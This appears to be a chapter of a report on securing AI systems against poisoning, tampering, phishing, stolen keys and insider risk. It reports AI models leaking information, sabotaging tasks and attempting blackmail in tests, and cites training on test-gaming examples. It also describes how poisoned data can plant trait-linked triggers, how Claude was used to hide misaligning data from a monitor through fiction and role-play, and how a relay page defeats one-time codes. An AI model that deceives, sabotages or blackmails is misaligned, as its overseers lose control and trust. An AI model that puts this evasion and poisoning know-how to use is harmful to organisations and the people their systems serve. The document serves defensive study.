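In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another copy's behavior from unrelated text. A fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt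 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

Their proposed explanation is that the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the data do not show which of the two goes with German. The model mostly links the habit to the task, which takes up far more of each example, so the habit does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the model links the habit to the name instead. With constants they chose for illustration, their simple regression model predicts that the student will pick up about 3% of the habit from the poisoned lists alone and about 76% with the clean lists added.

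The pattern also appeared with old-fashioned bird names, a small image classifier and a harmful trait. To test the harmful trait, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on examples of a model gaming its tests under a special instruction. Under the same instruction, 6.7% of Qwen's answers were misaligned (they showed harmful aims its developers did not want), compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a mostly clean training set of the same size, the rate reached 15.7%, and it hardly changed under an ordinary instruction.

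The language experiments used only two small models and data made for the purpose. The clean examples generally had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and a large enough amount of poisoned data sometimes worked without them. Still, a team that tests each contractor's data separately can miss a fault that appears only when the batches are combined, so it should also test a model trained on all of them together.

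Many developers screen training examples with automated monitors. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told the company's model Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers describe the setup as deliberately one-sided, and they never deployed the resulting models. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences.

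An outsider may get one chance to slip data past a monitor, but an employee who can run the monitor can practice as often as they like if nobody tracks the runs. The team can limit and log these runs, and investigate when someone resubmits the same batch 40 times with small changes.

### Controls before and during training

The first control is restricted write access. Researchers need to read a shared dataset, but few need to change it. The storage system can make the finished dataset read-only and hold additions in a queue until a second person approves them. The training software also needs protection, and each job can start from a fixed, checked copy that researchers cannot edit. If ByteDance had done this, an intern who logged in to a colleague's machine could have stopped a run but could not easily have altered the software for the next one.

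Another control is to record where training data came from. When the benefits agency exports old decision letters for fine-tuning, its software can record each letter's case number, who exported it and when, and a hash of the text. Just before training, the software recomputes every hash and looks up every case. This exposes invented letters, which have no matching case, and letters edited after export, which no longer match their hashes. LlamaGen's team could have used a similar check. If the noise was in the stored text model, comparing that file's hash with the public original's would have exposed the change in seconds. If the code added the noise as the model loaded, the hashes would have matched, and only a check of the code would have helped.

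An authentic letter can still be a bad training example. If one office refused claims unfairly for years, its letters will pass every check of origin, and a model trained on them will learn to refuse claims unfairly too.

The record belongs in a separate file, outside the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest that templates and tags that identify a source be removed or standardised before the data is mixed, because one of them could serve as the trigger. They have not yet tested whether this works.

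Reproducible training means fixing the order of the data, the random numbers and the software versions, so that a second run gives the same result. According to the statement, one of Tian's changes scrambled the order of the data differently each time, so engineers could not repeat a failure to study it. When training is reproducible, a separate team can repeat part of a run on freshly installed machines and compare the weights, and if runs normally match, the first mismatch is a warning. The weights seldom match exactly, because GPUs working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently, so a very small change might go unnoticed within the margin the team allows.

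The agency could repeat a whole fine-tuning run on a few thousand letters, but a supplier cannot repeat months of training and has to rerun randomly chosen stretches instead. If an insider tampered with one stretch in 20, rerunning 20 random stretches would catch it about 64% of the time. Rerunning training does not detect poisoned data, because the second run uses the same bad examples.

### Signing a model and verifying it

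Someone can still replace the model file after training ends. Publishing a hash of the file helps detect this, but a person who can replace the file on a server can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of linked keys. The supplier signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one.

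Suppose the supplier is sending the benefits agency a new version of its model. The supplier's release software computes a hash of each file, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The release engineer then uses a secure device to sign the manifest. The private key never leaves the device, which can require a second person's approval before signing.

The agency receives the files, the manifest and the signature. It already has the public key, which it obtained separately when it signed the contract, so nobody who controls the download can substitute a different one. The agency's software uses the key to check that the supplier signed this exact manifest. It then recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest. If either check fails, the software does not load the model. The software should repeat both checks each time the model starts,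 because someone could overwrite a file after delivery.

If a cloud engineer changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches the manifest. If the engineer also updates the manifest to match, the signature check fails. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the supplier's signature does not cover a version that the agency has trained further. The agency has to sign that version itself and decide who holds the key.

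The check answers a narrow question, as these cases show:

| What somebody does | Does the signature check pass? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the weights after signing | No | The check itself |
| Uses the signing key on an altered model | Yes | A second signer with an independent copy of the hash |
| Alters the training code | Yes | A rerun on freshly installed machines |
| Plants bad examples before training | Yes | Records of data origin, tests of the finished model |
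| Reloads an old signed version with a known fault | Yes | A list of the versions now approved |

An insider who signs models can put a valid signature on one that has been tampered with. A second signer helps only if they take the hash directly from the training system and compare it with the hash of the file to be released. An insider who also controls the training system can still make the two hashes match.

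The former ByteDance colleagues allege that an image generator Tian set up for them to try, supposedly the model his project was training, was really a publicly available model called PixArt. The engineers who installed it received a sealed program that they could not inspect. If the allegation is true, a signature from Tian on that program would have proved only that it came from him. Comparing its weights with those from the training run would have exposed the switch.

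Everyone who signs a model may be honest even if its training data is bad. If an insider has planted 250 letters in the data, the training software learns from them as designed, the release engineer signs the right file and the agency verifies it correctly. Testers can look for the backdoor in the finished model, but they would have to guess the trigger. The agency does not see most of a supplier's training data, so it has to ask the supplier who could add to it, who approved the additions and whether the records still exist.

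## Phishing of AI staff and what multi-factor authentication stops

Tian Keyu had his own login at ByteDance, but an outsider who wants to change a model has to take over someone else's. Outsiders often start with phishing, sending a message that tricks the reader into giving away a login or opening a harmful file. The standard defence is multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a device. MFA is very good at making stolen passwords useless, but it would have done little to stop several recent attempts on AI companies.

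### Emails to AI specialists

In May 2024, a few people connected to one leading US AI organisation received an email that mentioned an AI tool. It came from a free email account, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), and was meant to install SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (a program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere). Proofpoint, the email-security company that found the campaign, said in its *Security Brief* that the wider targets were US universities, companies and government bodies working on AI.

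The malware was adapted from an old and common program, but the senders had chosen the recipients carefully, since there were fewer than ten. Axios described the senders as a Chinese-speaking group. Proofpoint was more cautious. Its only evidence of who they were was traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns, and it could not link the group with high confidence to any particular state objective.

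OpenAI staff received similar emails that year from the same group, known as SweetSpecter. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported that the group posed as a ChatGPT user writing to customer support. The emails contained malware designed to steal information. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*, OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their company inboxes. But a company's filter does not protect an employee's personal inbox. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reported that the group had meanwhile been using OpenAI's models to research software flaws and write code, until the company banned its accounts.

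In both campaigns, the senders wanted the reader to run a program rather than type a password. MFA does not check attachments, so the protection had to come from mail filters and the computer itself.

In November 2025, an attacker used text messages to phish staff at Mixpanel, an analytics firm whose software OpenAI had put on the website for its API customers. The attacker copied some of those customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned the customers that someone could use the details to write convincing phishing messages.

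### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Intruders can also get in through software flaws, without a person making a mistake. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral earlier that year. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic was using. In less than 12 hours they reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

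Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it involved only a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. Users' conversations with Claude and Anthropic's source code and model weights were safe, according to the company's statement in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details.

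The two companies disagree about how easy it was. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up before turning to other firms' software. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours began when it turned to the other firms' software. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Each company has a commercial interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security work and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

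According to Anthropic, nothing Cathedral reached would have let it change Claude's answers. That access could still have helped someone phish the people who can change them. An email that mentions last Tuesday's meeting and is written the way colleagues write on Slack is far more convincing than a stranger's question about an AI tool.

### How each kind of login works

A **password** is a secret that the user types and the site checks, usually by comparing hashes so it does not have to store the password. Anyone who learns it can use it from anywhere. Many people reuse passwords, so a password stolen from one site often opens accounts on others.

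A **one-time code** shows that the user has a particular phone. When an administrator sets up an authenticator app, the site and the phone store the same random key. Every 30 seconds, each combines the key with the current time, computes a hash and reduces it to six digits. The user types the digits from the phone, and the site checks that they match its own. Codes sent by text message are simpler but weaker. The site generates a number and texts it to the user, so a criminal who persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card receives the code instead.

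With **push approval**, the phone asks whether the user is trying to log in, and the user taps yes. Some people tap yes just to stop the messages. In September 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in until the contractor accepted one of the requests. Many services now use number matching, in which the user has to enter on the phone a number shown on the login page, so someone who is not logging in has no number to enter.

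Smart cards and passkeys use a private key and a matching public key, as a supplier does when it signs a model. A **smart card** holds a private key that never leaves its chip. US federal employees carry one called a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, and the Pentagon has its own version. The user inserts the card and types a PIN, which unlocks the chip and is never sent to the site. The card then signs a record of the messages that set up this encrypted connection, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

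A **passkey** works similarly without a card. During registration, the user's phone, laptop or USB security key creates a new pair of keys for one site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. For each login, the site sends a random number called a challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the address of the site the browser is connected to. A stolen signature won't work for a later login because each login has a different challenge.

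### One administrator and a fake login page

Suppose a stranger, not Ortiz, used the account *j.ortiz* to replace the benefits agency's system prompt at 18:42 that Thursday. At 18:30 Ortiz gets an email saying that an update to the assistant has failed, with a link to what looks like the agency's login page. The page is a relay that passes everything Ortiz types to the real site and everything the real site displays back to Ortiz, so it looks right because most of what Ortiz sees is genuine.

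Ortiz types the password. The relay passes it to the real site, which accepts it and asks for a one-time code, and the fake page then asks Ortiz for the same code. Ortiz reads six digits off the phone and types them in. Two seconds later the relay has entered them on the real site, within the 30 seconds.

The real site now returns a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The relay keeps the token. Ortiz sees a message that the update has been fixed and goes home, while the stranger uses the token to open the prompt editor.

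The code failed because it proves only that someone has just read the right digits from Ortiz's phone. It isn't tied to the page where Ortiz typed them. Push approval fails in the same way, even with number matching, because the relay can copy the number from the real page to the fake one.

If Ortiz used a passkey, the relay would forward the real site's challenge, but the browser would offer only passkeys registered for the address it was connected to. Ortiz has none for the fake address, so the login would fail. Even if a fault made the device sign anyway, the signature would cover the fake address, and the real site would reject it. The relay could not change the address without invalidating the signature.

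A smart card defeats the relay because its signature is valid only for the encrypted connection it was made on. Ortiz's browser has one connection to the relay, and the relay has a separate one to the real site, so the relay cannot use the card's signature to log in as Ortiz.

MFA of this kind is called phishing-resistant because its proof is cryptographically tied to the real site or system, so Ortiz doesn't have to notice the odd web address. The stranger can still try to get round it by claiming on the fake page that passkeys are out of order and asking for a code instead. This works if the account still accepts codes, so the agency has to switch off the weaker methods for administrators as well as add a stronger one.

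### How well MFA has worked

The best-known measurements are several years old. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asked for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers counted how often this stopped the hijacker. Google's summary of the work gave these rates:

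| Extra proof | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Targeted attacks are the main concern for an administrator of a government AI system, and about a quarter of them got past text-message codes. Security keys stopped every attack, but that result should be read with caution because few people used the keys in 2019, and those who did were probably more careful than most.

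In a more recent study, *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft examined business accounts that showed suspicious activity. They reviewed a sample by hand and compared how often intruders had taken over accounts with and without MFA. They estimated that MFA reduced the risk of takeover by 99.2%, or by 98.6% if the password had already leaked.

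Because this was not an experiment, the estimate may partly reflect other protections at organisations that turn on MFA. It is also an average over every kind of attack, and most attacks are crude. Microsoft said in its *Digital Defense Report 2025* that more than 97% of the identity attacks it saw were attacks on passwords, such as trying common ones on thousands of accounts. MFA defeats nearly all of these, so the average protection would be high even if a relay attack aimed at one administrator usually succeeded.

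A phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 gives better evidence about relayed codes, although its targets were mostly ordinary technology companies, not AI developers or agencies. The attackers texted employees links to fake login pages that asked for a password and then a code. Group-IB, a security firm that examined the stolen data, counted 9,931 compromised accounts at more than 130 organisations and 5,441 records that included MFA codes.

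At least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received the messages, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The attackers still could not log in, because every Cloudflare employee had a security key that worked only with the real site. At Twilio, a communications company, the same attackers got in and reached customer data, and Twilio afterwards gave security keys to all its staff. Two companies are not a controlled comparison, but the keys did protect Cloudflare after employees had given away their passwords.

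### Ways around a strong login

A session token lets its holder skip the login, so stealing one bypasses even a passkey. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI did this to OpenAI in July 2026 as part of OpenAI's bug bounty, which protected them from being sued. They described the work in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The researchers began with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on another company's software. A flaw in how that software handled certain images let them into the forum's server, where they found users' login tokens. A second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on (one login for several sites), meant the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, and one employee's ChatGPT account was connected to the company's private code repository. To prove they had access, the researchers used that account to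 propose a change to a document in the repository, and then stopped.

OpenAI did not accept the proposed change and paid them $6,500. *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng (凤凰网) that retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the store holds the methods that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but probably not the weights. OpenAI said its review had found limited reading of file information and code changes.

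The researchers didn't have to fool any employees, because the employees had already logged in, perhaps with strong MFA. But changing the code required different permissions from reading it. Someone else had to approve any edit proposed from the account, so the review step protected the code after the login protections had failed.

Much of the skill came from Claude. A version reserved for security professionals failed to exploit the image flaw, but a newer model, released that evening, had succeeded by the next day. Such skill is also cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the median cost at $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra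 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

An agency can make a stolen token less useful by setting tokens to expire after a few hours, or by tying each one to a key on the user's device so that a copy fails elsewhere. It can also require a fresh passkey signature before any dangerous action. If the benefits agency required one for prompt changes, the stranger with Ortiz's token could read the prompt at 18:42 but not replace it. If staff suspect a theft, they have to cancel the account's tokens as well as change the password, because on many systems an old token keeps working after the password changes.

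**Infected devices** are harder to deal with. If SugarGh0st were running on Ortiz's laptop, the intruder could wait for Ortiz to log in with a passkey and then use the same browser. Tying the token to the laptop would not help, because the requests would come from that laptop. Requiring a fresh signature helps more, since Ortiz has to touch the key, but the malware could time its request for when Ortiz expects to be asked. This is one reason some organisations give administrators a separate computer without email.

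An attacker can get around MFA by persuading a help desk to reset it. People lose phones and break security keys, so somebody must be able to reset their logins. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack that it says cost $380 million. According to the complaint, which includes transcripts of the calls, a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password and an MFA reset, and Cognizant's staff provided both without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, not to manage its security.

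It is safer for the help desk to call the employee's manager on a number already on file, or to ask the employee to appear in person. The agency can also register two security keys for each administrator at the start and lock one in a safe, so that losing a key seldom requires a reset. Even with these safeguards, a help-desk worker who can reset an administrator's login can log in as that administrator, and so belongs on the agency's list of people with privileged access.

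Software that connects with an API key never meets the login page, so MFA on staff accounts does not protect it.

MFA also doesn't stop an authorised insider. If Ortiz wants to change how the assistant treats a group of applicants, the passkey will confirm Ortiz's identity and the change will go through. MFA does make the investigation easier, because a stolen password alone can no longer explain the log entry. Investigators still have to rule out a stolen token, an infected laptop and a recent reset, but each of those usually leaves traces.

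### The federal rule and how far agencies have followed it

In January 2022 the White House budget office ordered civilian agencies, in memo M-22-09, to use phishing-resistant MFA for their staff, contractors and partners by the end of September 2024. The memo told agencies to stop accepting text-message codes, app codes and push approvals for these users' routine logins. For members of the public who use government websites, agencies only had to offer a phishing-resistant option. A separate presidential memorandum that month required MFA on national security systems, which include the Pentagon's classified networks.

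NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, which the institute revised in the summer of 2025, supply the technical definitions. Under the guidelines, a code that a person types by hand never counts as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties it to the session. They define three levels of assurance for logins, and an agency chooses among them according to the harm a false login could do:

- The first level allows a password alone.
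- The second requires two kinds of proof. Ordinary users must have a phishing-resistant option, and federal staff and contractors must use one. A passkey that a cloud service copies between the user's devices is acceptable.
- The third requires a private key that nobody can copy off its device, such as the one in a smart card. Users also have to log in again at least every 12 hours.

An administrator who can rewrite the instructions behind 2,000 benefit claims a week seems a clear candidate for the third level. A copied passkey is only as safe as the cloud account that copies it, which may be the administrator's personal account. The 12-hour limit also restricts how long a stolen token works, though an attacker needs only a few minutes to change a prompt.

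Evidence on compliance is patchy. In January 2023, well before the deadline, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that the department had failed to enforce MFA on 25 of its 28 most valuable systems. The inspectors also tested the password hashes of about 86,000 accounts and cracked 21% of them, including 288 accounts with elevated privileges. The most common password, used on 478 accounts, was "Password-1234". On a system without MFA, an attacker could have logged in as one of these users with only the cracked password.

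The Agriculture Department did better with about 40,000 staff who could not use the standard smart card, including seasonal workers and laboratory staff whose cards would not survive decontamination. It gave them logins based on the same technology as passkeys, mostly built into their laptops, according to a November 2024 account by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Neither case shows how many agencies met the deadline or how many administrator accounts still accept a code as a fallback.

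The memo applies to agency systems, so the contractor's platform administrator at the benefits agency needs phishing-resistant MFA. The supplier's release engineer works on the supplier's own systems, where the supplier chooses the login method. The agency can require phishing-resistant MFA in the contract. It should also ask about fallback methods and the help desk, since a supplier can truthfully say that all its engineers have passkeys while their accounts still accept a code sent by text message.

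## Stolen service keys and AI agents with administrator rights

When the benefits agency's assistant sends a claim to the model, nobody is there to insert a smart card, so the software usually sends an API key with the request. The service accepts that key from anyone who holds it, however strong the MFA on staff accounts. Such a key is called a bearer credential, and it works from any computer unless the customer has added further limits.

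A key for Microsoft's Azure cloud is a random string of 52 numbers and letters, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys. The number of possible keys has at least 81 digits, so guessing one is hopeless, and thieves look for copies instead. A programmer may paste a key into code while testing it and later publish the code without removing the key, and criminals run programs that search code for keys. They also take keys during break-ins, and intruders used a stolen key to get into US Treasury computers in 2024.

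### What a stolen key can do

Microsoft divides requests to its Azure OpenAI service into three groups. Inference requests send a prompt to a model and return the answer. Authoring requests upload files and start fine-tuning. Control-plane requests create and deploy models.

A thief whose key allows only inference cannot change anyone else's answers, but can run up the agency's bill, use up its quota until caseworkers' requests fail, and produce material that appears under the agency's name in the provider's records. If the key gives access to the whole assistant rather than just the model, the thief can also ask about claimants and read whatever the assistant retrieves.

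Authoring rights are more dangerous. A thief who has them could add a few hundred harsh decision letters to the agency's fine-tuning data, and those letters would remain after the key was cancelled. Someone with control-plane rights could put a different model behind the assistant within hours. How much a thief could change the filters depends on the customer as well as the credential, because Microsoft gives full control of them only to customers it has approved. An approved customer's administrator credentials are therefore more useful to a thief.

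An Azure key may also allow more than its owner expects. Microsoft says that keys serve "data plane" requests, which include authoring as well as inference. A key that an agency put in a program only to query a model might therefore also upload training files. The agency can test this by trying to upload a file with the key.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. It blamed a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made the images, many of which were sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's legal complaint alleges that there were thousands of harmful images. The victims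 it describes were American companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, not government agencies.

Microsoft said in its public announcement that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint, filed the same day, it said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. Both statements can be true if some keys came from published code and others from break-ins, and Microsoft did find that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades stolen data.

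Microsoft also did not say how long the stolen keys had been working before July. It noticed their misuse because of the content the thieves generated. Its monitoring checks for harmful content and suspicious patterns of use, so a thief who asked harmless questions at a modest rate might have gone undetected for much longer. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have this monitoring changed or switched off so that Microsoft's staff can't read their prompts. A government agency has good reasons to apply, but it would then have to watch for misuse of its keys itself.

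Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Members of the group then began blaming one another. One person emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that a single service selling this access had more than 3,500 users, though that person had a motive to accuse rivals. In February 2025 Microsoft named four men, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. The lawsuit may have disrupted the business, but someone still has to cancel each stolen key to stop it working.

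### The xAI key on GitHub

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that on 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), accidentally published a private xAI key in a script called "agent.py" on GitHub. Elez had access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration and three government departments.

The key was first found by GitGuardian, a company that scans published code for secrets and automatically alerts the people affected. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, established that the key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models, including a version of Grok 4 created four days earlier. He emailed Elez, and the code was removed shortly afterwards. But the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on Monday, the day xAI announced its Pentagon agreement, so it remained usable for at least about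 a day.

Taking down the code did little good while the key still worked, since anyone who had already seen it could have kept a copy. However, the article describes a key for sending queries to models, and nothing in the article suggests that a stranger could have used it to alter Grok or open a government database. Caturegli worried that a developer who cannot keep an API key private may be just as careless with government data.

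A single leak would be weak evidence for that, but this was the second of its kind within months. Another xAI key had been on GitHub for two months that spring, and it gave access to models built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. KrebsOnSecurity's July article calls the person responsible for the earlier leak a DOGE employee, but KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had called the same person an xAI employee on 1 May.

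### Protecting keys, and replacing them

Scanning code for keys works best before publication. The benefits agency can set its code storage to reject any file containing text in the format of a known key, which would probably have stopped Elez's script. If public sites are scanned afterwards, as GitGuardian does, criminals running similar searches may find the keys first. A supplier can automatically cancel any of its keys that appear in public code, but this also breaks any legitimate software using them.

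A **vault** is a guarded store for secrets. The assistant's software fetches its key from the vault when it starts, so the key doesn't have to appear in the code and programmers don't have to see it. The vault also logs each fetch. But the software has to prove to the vault that it is entitled to the key, and if it does this with a password in a file, the agency still has a secret stored outside the vault.

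Narrowly limiting each key's permissions reduces what a thief can do with it. The agency can give the assistant a key that can only send prompts to one model, works only from the agency's own network, and stops working once it reaches a daily spending limit. The release software gets a separate key for deployments. Engineers tend to resist this because one broad key makes everything work the first time.

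**Rotation** means replacing a key on a schedule. If the agency replaces its keys every 90 days and a thief copies one at a random moment, the copy works for 45 days on average. This is poor protection against a thief who needs only five minutes, but it helps with thefts that nobody notices. Monthly rotation would have cut short the two-month xAI leak. Rotation often fails because nobody remembers every program that uses the old key, and staff put off replacing it for fear of breaking one. Services can make rotation easier by accepting both the old and new keys while staff update the programs.

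The best remedy is to have no lasting key. The agency registers the assistant with the cloud's identity service as a workload, meaning a particular program running in a particular place, and lists what it may do. When the program starts, the cloud platform issues a signed statement confirming the program's identity. The identity service checks the signature and issues a token that lasts, say, an hour and allows only the listed actions. The program sends the token with each request and gets a new one before it expires.

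A programmer then has no key to paste into a script, and a copied token works for half an hour on average. The log also identifies the program, which isn't possible with a shared key. Microsoft recommends these tokens, issued by its Entra ID service, for live systems, but says keys are still the default for most of Azure.

Two gaps remain. An intruder who controls the machine can keep collecting new tokens throughout the intrusion. An administrator who can edit the register can give another program the assistant's rights, so changes to the register need a second person's approval.

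### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Some of the programs that hold these credentials are now AI agents. An agent that restarts servers, edits settings or releases new software needs an administrator's permissions, and anyone who can give the agent instructions can use those permissions through it.

The largest known example occurred outside government, at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 20 October 2026, thieves used one of its internal AI tools to get closer to the wallets, and nine days later they took about $6.3 billion. They wanted money rather than control of a model. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

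*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the company's own report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew about the engineer's work and colleagues. In September they offered a second engineer a job at a fake company and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves payments, and within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency. They then moved on to other currencies, including bitcoin. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about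 $2.85 billion.

Workbrew, which sells software meant to prevent bad downloads and naturally stresses the one in June, gives more detail in *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026). It says that one of the two developers was the engineer from June, and that a token on that engineer's machine let the attackers install a program on the other developer's machine, which ran the script. So resetting the credentials in June had worked, but four months later the attackers stole new ones from the same person.

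People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, blamed "vibe coding", or having AI write one's software, because the engineer in June had been looking for an AI coding tool. That seems exaggerated, since the malware was in the installer and an engineer looking for any other popular program could have clicked on the same sort of advertisement. Binance called the theft "a sophisticated, multi-stage campaign", according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*.

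Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. For him, the only novelty was that the victim's own AI had helped. He said that every other step was classic, including the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and that "none of it required a model".

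Neither Constantin nor Workbrew explains whose permissions the tool was using, so it is unclear how much it helped the attackers. It only saved them effort if it was limited to the second engineer's permissions, but if it had wider permissions of its own, it gave them access to machines that the engineer's account could not reach. Security engineers call a program misused to gain such access a confused deputy, because it applies its own authority to a request from somebody who lacks it.

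The usual defence is to let an agent take an action only if both the agent and the person instructing it have permission. At the benefits agency, an agent that can edit the system prompt would then refuse to do so for a caseworker who lacks that permission. The log should record the person as well as the agent, and a deployment should still require a second person's approval. That approval might have been the most useful safeguard at Binance, since the first five wallets were empty within four minutes, before anyone was likely to react.

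Binance afterwards rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). As a cheaper measure, Segal suggested that employers promise in advance not to punish employees who report a suspected fake job interview, since reporting one means admitting to job-hunting.

### Apollo's case for treating models as insider risks

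At Binance a person misused the tool, but agents can also cause harm with no intruder involved. Apollo Research, a research organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a memorandum on this risk in June 2026. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should treat the models they deploy as they treat employees who could betray or damage them.

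The argument for treating AI models as insiders starts from the US government's definition, in which an insider has authorised access and could use it to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In tests, researchers have seen models leak information, sabotage tasks and attempt blackmail, and models also make mistakes. Because the definition covers unwitting harm, the argument does not depend on whether a model can intend anything.

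The government's insider programmes, however, cover people, not AI models. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the web version of the memorandum, cites a 2017 statute and a Pentagon instruction that refer to "a person", and a rule for contractors that defines an insider as "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model under the conditions it will work in, monitor it continuously, and add controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They also propose deciding in advance which behaviour would make a model lose its access.

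These are sensible proposals, but the memorandum overstates the case for them. It calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, while conceding that misbehaviour in a staged test does not show that a model will misbehave in use. It suggests that models may be the greater risk because no insider programme covers them, but it does not estimate how often deployed models do harm. Ordinary computer-security rules still apply to models, since they are software. Apollo also recommends the kind of testing it does itself.

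### Where the comparison with people holds

Staff vetting applies in part to AI models. Investigators look into an applicant's debts and foreign contacts because they cannot test the applicant with a thousand temptations. Testers can do roughly that with a model, and they can repeat a case with one detail changed. But even if a model passes 3,000 tests without a fault, its true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which at the benefits agency would mean two bad recommendations a week. A model may also behave differently in real work than in a test.

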